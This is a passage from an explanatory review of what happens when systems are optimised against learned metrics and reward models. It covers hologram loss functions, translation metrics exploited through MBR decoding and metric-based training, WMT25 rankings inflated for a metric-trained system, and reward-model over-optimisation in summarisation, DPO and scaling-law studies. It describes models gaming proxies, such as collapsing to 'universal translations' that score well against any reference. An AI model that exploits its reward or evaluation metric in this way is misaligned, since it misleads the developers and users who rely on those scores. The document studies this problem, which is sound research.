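In the main study, 12 people compared holograms of five computer-generated scenes, none of which had been used for tuning. They switched between two versions and the original, then chose the version closer to the original. The versions came from five loss functions at four frame rates. Chen and colleagues collected 4,362 comparisons and excluded one participant as an outlier.

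On average, people preferred HoOPOE to the next best loss function 68% of the time, a lead of about 0.7 JOD. They preferred 240 frames per second to 120 about 74% of the time, so switching to HoOPOE gave almost as large a gain as doubling the frame rate, without any change to the hardware.

Part of HoOPOE's lead may have come from optimising eight frames together in its full version, while the other loss functions optimised each frame separately. A version of HoOPOE without time weights, which also treated the frames separately, still beat plain squared error in the same colour space. This is the clearest evidence that the 12 tuned weights helped. HoOPOE also won a later test with single frames and 18 participants.

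Chen and colleagues tried adding masking, contrast sensitivity and local contrast to HoOPOE, and each made the holograms worse, even though removing either masking or contrast sensitivity from CVVDP had made its predictions of human judgements much less accurate. One possible reason is that HoOPOE's tuned weights already adjust the importance of contrast in each band, so a separate sensitivity model may count the same effect twice. Chen and colleagues left these variants out of the viewing study, so the evidence that the additions made the holograms worse is their own comparison of the results.

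The main study also left out some important competitors to HoOPOE. After preliminary trials, Chen and colleagues dropped CVVDP, MS-SSIM (the winner of Yang and colleagues' test) and *MILO* (2025), a learned metric that its designers recommend both for predicting quality and as a loss function.

Participants in the main study saw simulated holograms on an ordinary OLED screen, at only one of the five focal distances. Chen and colleagues chose an ordinary screen because a real holographic display adds its own faults. They also tried HoOPOE on real holographic hardware and judged it the best from photographs. In another test, 18 people still preferred it when the simulated modulator had larger or smaller pixels, even without retuning. But the viewing studies used few scenes, and hologram design is the only application they tested.

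### Loss functions trained for one restoration task

Mustafa, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss*, had already designed loss functions around the faults of a particular task, without fitting them to human judgements. They damaged a single photograph, for example with JPEG compression. One network learned to repair the damage, while a set of discriminators learned to distinguish its repairs from the original. The researchers then froze the discriminators and used them as LPIPS uses VGG, to compare a restored image with its original.

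Mustafa and colleagues used this method to train four networks, two for enlarging images, one for removing noise and one for removing JPEG artefacts. They asked online participants which of two restored images was closer to the original, and collected 1,400 comparisons for each network. Their loss function ranked first for all four, although on one enlargement network its lead over a mixture of MS-SSIM and absolute error was negligible. For removing JPEG artefacts, discriminators trained on noise gave visibly worse results than those trained on JPEG damage.

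The JPEG discriminators would make poor general quality metrics because they could not separate ordinary photographs from scrambled ones. Across eight loss functions, Mustafa and colleagues found little correlation between how well a loss function predicted people's ratings and how much people liked the images it produced. But a good loss function can also be a good predictor. HoOPOE predicted people's judgements of the collection of videos with display faults better than SSIM, MS-SSIM and LPIPS did, without retuning.

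Chen and colleagues tuned HoOPOE by running the full optimisation for every set of weights they tried and scoring the resulting holograms with CVVDP. The outer search could therefore reject weights that produced bad holograms, provided that CVVDP scored those holograms poorly. Mustafa and colleagues' method lacks this check. Their discriminators stay fixed while the restoration network trains, so they cannot adapt if the network learns to exploit a flaw in them.

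## Machine translation chosen or trained by learned metrics

Chen and colleagues used CVVDP to score finished holograms, but only while setting 12 weights. Developers of translation software often use a metric to choose among finished translations of each sentence, and some also train their systems on the metric. The leading metrics in this field are neural networks fitted to people's ratings of translations.

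### How COMET and MetricX work

Older metrics compare a translation with a reference, usually a professional's translation of the same text. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Both give low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

COMET instead predicts the rating a person would give a translation. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), COMET's developers started with XLM-R, a language model already trained on text in many languages. They added a layer that turns the model's output into a single score, then trained the network on source sentences, translations, references and human ratings. Most of the ratings are scores from 0 to 100 that annotators gave to systems at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

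Google's MetricX and an earlier metric, BLEURT, were also trained on human ratings. MetricX estimates how bad the errors are, so a lower score is better. COMET and MetricX have no-reference versions, which translation researchers call quality estimation metrics.

These metrics agree with human ratings much better than BLEU does, but they are trained mostly on valid translations, so their scores for other kinds of output can be odd. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMET gave a real English–German system an average of 0.84 and a file of empty lines 0.34. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced a system's Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, the average fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. Unrelated sentences in Russian scored 0.46. Zouhar and colleagues advise setting the score to zero for empty lines and for text in the wrong language.

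### Choosing a translation by minimum Bayes risk

A translation model usually writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. In *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable next piece. *Beam search* keeps several promising partial translations and returns the most probable complete one it finds.

*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding uses a metric instead. The model generates many candidates at random, according to its own probabilities. Nobody has a reference for a new sentence, so each candidate serves as a stand-in reference for the others. The computer scores every candidate against the rest and keeps the one with the highest average. In symbols, it picks the candidate y with the largest value of

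(1/|S|) × Σ u(y, s),

where S is the set of stand-in references, s is one of them and u is the metric. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from a wrong choice.

Suppose a German sentence says that Green left the band in 1970, and the model produces three candidates:

- A: Green left the band in 1970.
- B: Green quit the group in 1970.
- C: Green left the group in 1980.

A hypothetical metric scores A against B at 0.84, A against C at 0.91, and B against C at 0.89. The averages are 0.875 for A, 0.865 for B and 0.90 for C, so C wins even though its year is wrong. C scores well because it shares a verb with A and a noun with B, and the metric deducts little for the year. If the metric deducted another 0.10 for mismatched years, C would average 0.80 and A would win with 0.825.

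With a no-reference metric, a translation system can replace MBR decoding with best-of-n sampling, which takes much less computation. For 128 candidates, best-of-n takes 128 evaluations per sentence, while MBR decoding takes about 16,000 comparisons.

### Wrong numbers and names

The example simplifies a real case. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 candidate translations for each sentence, in both directions between English and German. When they used COMET to choose among them, they got a translation in which Green left the band in 1980.

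They then checked every number in the chosen translations. Choosing by BLEU gave genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers, and choosing by chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) gave 4.6%. The figure was 7.2% for a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on ratings based on detailed error annotations, so more careful human judgements did not prevent the problem.

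People's names were also less accurate, at least in translations into German. Their F1 score against the reference, which falls when names are missing or wrong, was 70 for beam search, 62 for chrF++ and 54 for the 2020 COMET. In translations into English, COMET did about as well as BLEU.

Amrhein and Sennrich tested whether COMET itself was at fault by making small changes to good translations and measuring how far the score fell. The average fall was 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. The pattern was the same when they scored against human references instead of the model's own candidates, so using candidates as references was not the only cause.

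In an earlier test at WMT, COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. A metric can pass that test even if it deducts very little for the wrong number. In MBR decoding, where the candidates differ in many ways, smoother wording elsewhere can easily outweigh a small deduction.

Amrhein and Sennrich then trained COMET on such errors. They added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers or names to the 640,000 originals and lowered the altered examples' ratings. With the largest of three penalties, the F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for translations into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for translations into German, but beam search scored almost 96 in both directions. The score for names in German rose from 54 to 60, still below the score with chrF++. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R represents different numbers and rare names in very similar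 ways, which later training may not easily undo.

Retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems by no more than 0.006, so this standard check would not have shown which version handled numbers better.

### Higher scores without better translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* with a stronger translator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and many more metrics. They generated 128 candidates per sentence for 14 language pairs. The table shows average scores for greedy decoding and for MBR decoding with four metrics. XCOMET-XXL is a large, later member of the COMET family.

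| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET (2022) | chrF | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET (2022) | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

The translations chosen with each metric scored best on that metric. Choosing by MetricX cut the MetricX score by more than half and also improved the XCOMET-XXL score, but chrF and BLEU fell sharply.

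That fall in BLEU proves little by itself, because two equally good translations of a sentence can share hardly any words, as with "The parcel hasn't been sent yet" and "They still have not shipped it". BLEU also treats a harmless synonym and a serious mistranslation as the same kind of mismatch. Earlier studies by Freitag and colleagues had found that people preferred translations chosen by learned metrics, so the low overlap might have meant only that the wording was freer.

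Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark every error, with its type and severity, in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The marks add up to an error score from 0 to 25. Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese–English.

The table gives the error scores for two language pairs by type of text. The ensemble in the last column combines several metrics.

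| Text | Greedy decoding | MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

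Choosing by MetricX gave worse results than greedy decoding on Chinese reviews and manuals. No other difference from greedy decoding is statistically significant. On the reviews, choosing by MetricX lowered the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

For example, in one source sentence a seller says that an order has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a fluent translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. MetricX compares each candidate only with the other candidates, not with the source text, so it can choose a translation with a fluent mistake that many of them share.

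Kovacs and colleagues suggest that translations from older models were so clumsy that better fluency outweighed such mistakes. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, so there was less room to improve their fluency. This would explain why MBR decoding did better in the earlier studies. However, the study did not compare old and new models side by side, and it used only one rater per translation.

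### What related metrics share

Kovacs and colleagues found that checking MBR decoding with a metric other than the one used to choose the translations is not enough, though researchers had often assumed it was. Their raters judged translations chosen by MetricX-QE, the no-reference version of MetricX, to be worse than greedy ones. Six other learned metrics scored the chosen translations higher than the greedy ones, while the 2022 COMET and BLEURT scored them lower.

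A gain on one metric can carry over to another because the metrics make some of the same errors. Many start from the same language model. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores from COMET and UniTE, both built on XLM-R, moved closely together during training, as did scores from BLEURT and BERTScore, which both use BERT. Metrics built on different models may still learn from the same ratings, because the public ratings come from shared evaluation campaigns such as WMT's. If annotators often overlooked a wrong digit in fluent text, every metric fitted to their ratings could learn to overlook it too.

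When two metrics share an error, optimising one can raise the other by more than true quality improves. Suppose metric A's score is V + S + E₁ and metric B's is V + S + E₂, where V is true quality, S is the shared error, and E₁ and E₂ are the metrics' separate errors. All four are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If a search raises A by 3 points, V, S and E₁ each account for 1 point on average. B therefore rises by 2 points on average, although true quality rises by only 1. A metric that measured V without sharing A's errors would rise by 1.

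In the same model, averaging an ensemble of metrics like A and B cancels much of their separate errors but none of their shared error, S. True quality accounts for a third of the gain with one metric and 44% with four, but never more than half, however large the ensemble. Adding metrics with different weaknesses helps more than adding metrics related to those already in it.

Kovacs and colleagues' best ensemble combined learned metrics with word-overlap metrics. It ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. Overall, its translations had significantly fewer or milder errors than greedy ones (p < 0.001), and it did best on every language pair except English–Hindi. The word-overlap metrics may not be the main reason for its success, because an ensemble without them did better on some of the texts in the table and worse on others. In the seller example,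 the 2022 COMET and CometKiwi, a related metric that doesn't use a reference translation, both gave the wrong translation low scores, so a combination of learned metrics could have rejected it.

### Training on the metric

Training can exploit a metric's weaknesses further than MBR decoding can, because it can change which translations the model produces instead of only choosing among them. Yan and colleagues tested this with *minimum risk training*, which works in three steps.

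1. A model that has already learned to translate produces 12 candidates for a training sentence.
2. The metric scores each candidate against the reference.
3. Training adjusts the model to make the high-scoring candidates more probable.

They trained separate models on several metrics. The table shows how the English–German scores had changed by the time the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

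| Metric used in training | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% | −397% |

After training on BLEURT, the model produced the same clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. For another 386, it produced a version that differed in one capital letter. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference.

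They found many hotel reviews in the model's original training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. Training on BLEURT caused no such collapse in translations into English.

BARTScore scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and was not fitted to human ratings. A German–English translation model trained on it repeatedly output "Mallorca!". So training collapsed with one fitted metric and with BARTScore, but not with COMET or UniTE, which are both fitted. Kovacs and colleagues' results show why the rise in both COMET and UniTE scores is still weak evidence of better translation.

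Two remedies prevented the collapse under BLEURT. The simpler one was to add the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the reference word by word. Results were best with 40% or 60% of the weight on BLEURT. The other remedy was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. With this combination, the model stopped repeating itself, and the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, rose from 6.58 to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

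Yan and colleagues used metrics to judge most of this and had no panel of raters. They acknowledge that their method cannot find a flaw that all the metrics share. Readers can see without a panel that the universal translations are wrong, since a hotel review is plainly not a translation of the other sentences.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT provides a larger comparison because its organisers rank competing systems with metrics and then with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs. The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined scores from MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models acting as judges.

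A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using scores from XCOMET-XXL and a language model as rewards, and these rewards closely resembled parts of AutoRank. In the human ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 pairs, while Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically tied with the leader only for English–Italian and English–Korean.

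The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with the system that people rated highest on a scale from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1, the best possible, for all six language pairs.

| Language pair | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, best system | AutoRank, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.4 |
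| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 6.7 |

The Arabic result probably has a separate cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required. Metrics that do not check the target language can miss this, as COMET did with Ukrainian.

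Human judges still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for ten language pairs among open models with at most 20 billion parameters. The metrics overrated the system, but the results don't show whether metric-based training made its translations better or worse, because the contest did not include a version without that training. Kocmi and colleagues found similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

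The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic results might favour systems that used MBR decoding or quality estimation.

The bias matters beyond the automatic ranking, because in 2025 WMT also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge, usually about 18 per language pair. A good system with low metric scores could therefore miss the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that people would judge all systems except obviously bad ones, by comparing translations with each other. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes using similar comparisons to choose a translation, through a round-robin of votes between candidates. Its developers say this agrees with human judgements much better than standard metric-based selection.

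## Language-model reward models measured against a known standard

The WMT rankings show that metrics overrated some systems, but the organisers could not control how hard each developer had optimised for the metrics. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already controlled this in an experiment with human judges, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on people's choices between two summaries of the same post.

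### Summaries pushed too far

To see how far they could optimise against an early version of the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers with it as the reward, each with a different penalty on KL divergence. People then compared the models' summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

With light optimisation, people chose the model's summaries more often than before. With more optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The summarisers tested included one with a KL divergence of 250 nats. The final summarisers, which were trained with a later reward model, stopped at 14 to 18 nats and worked well. People preferred the smaller final summariser's output to summaries that writers had made of their own texts 61% of the time, compared with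 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate such summaries.

The researchers also compared the reward model with ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. They used best-of-n, generating up to 2,048 summaries of each post and selecting the one that scored highest. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the reward model, and its best result was much worse. Fitting the metric to human choices therefore allowed it to be optimised further, but only up to a point.

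Tests of the final reward models revealed flaws that training could exploit. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the better version higher only about 65% of the time, while other people chose it about 76% of the time. The smaller model usually scored summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories higher when the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, although people posting there are not asking for advice.

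### A reward model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model instead of human judges, which let them measure the whole curve in detail. Their experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3 models and had four steps.

1. As the gold model, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that had learned from human comparisons.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and collected 100,000 such comparisons.
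3. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. These were the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions like this one are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

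### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and looked for formulas that predict the average gold score R at each distance. These two fitted best:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and are estimated from the data separately for each method. In both formulas, a sets a steady rate of gain with distance, and b sets how quickly the gain erodes.

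The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, a/2b, as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b. It is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of samples determines how far best-of-n moves from that model. To derive this formula, let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. Keeping the best of n multiplies that output's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that are kept, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For the highest of n random draws, the average of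 ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. These values are invented, because the paper shows its coefficients only in graphs.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

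The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. Most of the gain comes from the first ten. The score then declines slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of samples. The gold score would return to 0 at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

Reinforcement learning can reach such distances much more easily, because it keeps changing the model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and returns to 0 at 55 nats.

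Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives without this defect fitted worse. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but the researchers found no formula that predicted it well.

### What moves the peak

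Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In both formulas, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed. The position of the reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b moves it much further out. In the example above, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

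More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

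A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. However, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that replacing the proxy during training should help. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a proxy trained on fresh labels. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. The prediction must fail if the rounds become too short.

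### What the gold model leaves out

The gold scores come from a model and can differ from human judgement. For the question about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge". Most readers would prefer "A sponge", but in this experiment the pothole answer counts as an improvement.

The gold model and the proxies were also built from the same family of language models, so they may share errors, as related translation metrics do. If they do, the gold curve understates the harm from over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlated reward models may limit how well their results apply in practice.

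The gold model's labels were also unrealistically consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. Human labels are far less consistent. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the hired judges agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A gold model also cannot capture the difference between what people choose and what they want.

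Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a design from Anthropic that stays closer to human data. Anthropic's researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The second reward model can detect errors that the first learned by chance from its half of the data. It will probably miss errors that came from the judges, because both halves contain the same kind of judgement.

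In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, human judges came to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest. This is important evidence that over-optimisation is not just a product of the gold-model design. It supports the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves, but not the exact formulas or coefficients, which describe GPT-3 models from 2022 measured against one gold model.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

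Many developers have since adopted methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the usual target, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal model for that target gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β).

Rearranging this gives the reward as β × ln(new probability/starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model until the resulting predictions match people's choices well. The language model's own probabilities then serve as an implicit reward model.

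Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms over-optimise too. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

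As the KL divergence grew, the share of wins rose and then fell. Models with a weak constraint generally did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. Repeating the same examples could not have caused this decline, since the models had not yet finished one pass through the data.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised at all. IPO's advantage may come from its training objective. DPO's objective keeps improving as the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers grows, whereas IPO's is best at a fixed gap and gets worse beyond it.

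Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall with distance, but do not show which formula describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause differs from that in ordinary reward-model training. DPO controls only the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison, and does not directly constrain answers that are not in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, any model that keeps them equal meets the DPO target equally well, whether the probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 50%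 and 0% or 1%, 1% and 98%. Training can therefore move almost all the probability to an answer that nobody has judged.

The researchers saw a similar shift in a small artificial task, where the training data contained a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

DPO tends to make answers longer, a known shortcut, so the researchers added a penalty on length. This changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. The standard here is also a model, since GPT-4 judged the summaries.

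### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

They proved this for a simplified model with four assumptions:

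- There is a large pool of possible answers, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p.
- The researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come.
- The starting model knows nothing about the rewards, so on average its answers are no better than a random one.

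Under these assumptions, the average gain over the starting model can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, including methods without a reward model. Its two parts have separate causes. The first comes from the KL divergence. If true reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. This matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

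The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so the best anyone can do is find the top answer among those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and because this bound grows logarithmically, further data becomes less and less valuable.

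Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000. The data limit the gain to 3.90, and allowing more than 7.6 nats cannot raise it further. With a million comparisons the limit is 4.45, so ten times the data raises it by only 14%. If the developer allows only 4 nats, the limit is 2.83 in both cases.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a good choice of comparisons achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are very large. The developer picks about √(2M) answers, compares every pair to find their full order, and then chooses the best relevant answer. The same law holds if the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, though the guarantee has a smaller constant.

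The theorem puts an upper limit on quality but does not by itself imply that quality falls after reaching that limit. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. With this proxy, allowing a larger KL divergence never lowers the expected true reward of the best model. A decline must come from the errors of real reward models, which the theorem does not describe.

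### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score.

They also tried exponential tilting, which gives more weight to answers with high proxy scores instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one. It approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but doesn't require training the language model.

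The table shows how well four formulas fitted the peak gold scores in some of these tests. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. Exact labels always favour the answer with the higher gold score. Noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them favoured the answer with the lower gold score.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
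| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The tests clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M. They distinguish much less well between √(ln M) and ln M, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. The √(ln M) curve fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy. Stiennon and colleagues had found similar diminishing returns with human labels. Each doubling of the data raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

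The law fitted even though the gold scores did not follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. On four prompts the researchers examined, the scores were all skewed towards low values. The tests are less informative about how large a KL divergence to allow, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the distance at which it occurs. They therefore do not directly check the advice to let the KL limit grow with ln M.

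Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to test with human preferences and to actually train the language model. With human judges, the ceiling might be lower than the law suggests. The law's noisy labels have independent errors, which average out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that many judges share, such as a preference for long answers, would not average out.

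## Whether agreement with human judgements predicts how a reward model holds up

Measuring a full over-optimisation curve takes a lot of computing, so developers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the better of two answers to the same prompt, measured on comparisons it has not seen. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used test of this kind, covers chat, reasoning and safety.

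The answers in such a test come from people or existing language models, not from a search for answers that the reward model under test scores highly. During training, however, the reward model scores the outputs of a language model that keeps changing to raise those scores. High accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore poorly predict accuracy on the answers that optimisation produces. Similarly, agreement with viewers' ratings hardly predicted which image metrics made good training targets.

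### What accuracy would imply if errors were simple

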